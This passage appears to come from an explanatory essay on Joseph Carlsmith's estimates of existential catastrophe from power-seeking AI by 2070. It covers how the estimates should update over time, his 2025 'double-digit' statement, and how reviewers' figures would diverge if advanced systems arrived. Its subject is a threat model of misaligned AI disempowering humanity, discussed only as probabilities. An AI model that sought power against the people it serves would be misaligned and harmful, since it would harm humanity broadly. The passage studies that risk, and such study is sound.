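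Her estimate should also change as time passes. Carlsmith's 2023 essay gives the example of someone who plans a long drive for three o'clock but might have to cancel it. The driver's chance of an accident that day rises as three o'clock approaches and the trip is still on. Once she is driving, it gradually falls as less of the journey remains. In the same way, confirmation that APS systems exist should first raise a person's estimate of AI risk by 2070, and safe years afterwards should lower it. The fall might be slow if systems keep getting more powerful, because the most dangerous years could be those closest to 2070.

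Carlsmith applies the same standard to reassuring evidence. He thinks that if he eventually meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, his earlier self should take that seriously too.

### Carlsmith's statements since 2021

Carlsmith announced the shorter version of the report in March 2023, and it came out as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Thorstad's 2026 paper takes its six premises directly from this chapter, and they still begin with "by 2070".

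Because the end year is fixed at 2070, the question covers a shorter period each time someone asks it. The period was 49 years when the report appeared and 45 when the book did. A forecaster who gave the same total risk both times would therefore think the remaining years somewhat more dangerous on average.

In November 2025, he gave an estimate that was not tied to a date. He was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than was typical there.

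This is hard to compare with his May 2022 estimate of more than 10%, although the two sound similar. "More than 10%" and "double-digit" could both mean 11%, or one could mean 12% and the other 60%. The earlier figure covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, while the later one has no cutoff and could include other ways AI might destroy humanity's future, such as its use by people seeking power. He gives no arrival probability or credences for the other premises, so readers can't tell from this statement how his p or c has changed since 2021.

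He says in the essay that he does not think the benefits of superintelligence justify the current risk of building it, and that he would like countries and companies to agree not to build it until people understand much better how to do so safely. Such an agreement, if it held, would delay superintelligence even if the APS premise were already true.

### Disagreement once arrival is certain

When everyone's p is 100%, each person's total equals their c, so all the disagreement about the total comes from the later premises. In the variance calculation for Carlsmith and ten of his reviewers, timing's share would fall from about a quarter to zero, because the logarithm of everyone's p would be zero. If the systems have visibly arrived, people also agree on the date, so different expected arrival dates, such as 2030 and 2060, can no longer cause disagreement.

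This would move the reviewers' totals further apart if they kept the later credences they gave between 2021 and 2023. Garfinkel's total would rise from 0.4% to 1.4% and Soares's from 77% to 90%, widening the range from 76 percentage points to 89. In practice, some reviewers would also change their later credences, especially those surprised by the arrival.

Carlsmith's 2023 essay shows how little arrival alone can change a very low estimate, using Thorstad's total of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with this estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. If they also thought AI would probably become as impressive as it is now, seeing this happen should less than double their estimate, leaving it below 0.00004%. A sceptic who expected fast progress and now feels that the risk is about 1% must have changed their mind about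 something other than arrival.

Many forecasters do not yet see arrival as early or already achieved. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give a 20% chance that, by 2100, most of them will still not agree that AGI exists. The critics Thorstad cites still doubt that powerful enough systems will be technically feasible by 2070. For people who think that only AI able to do every job could threaten humanity, the December 2024 answers that put full automation at 2098 are more relevant than any result about software agents. Differences in timing can still explain much of the disagreement between these groups and others.

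Even if the arrival of APS systems is certain, timing still matters to people who worry about stronger AI. Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10% within ten years, expects the danger to come from superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, so for him the uncertain first step is its arrival. If he gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and every catastrophe he has in mind required it, his estimate would imply a risk of more than 20% once it arrived. If he gave it only a 20% chance, the implied risk would be more than 50%.
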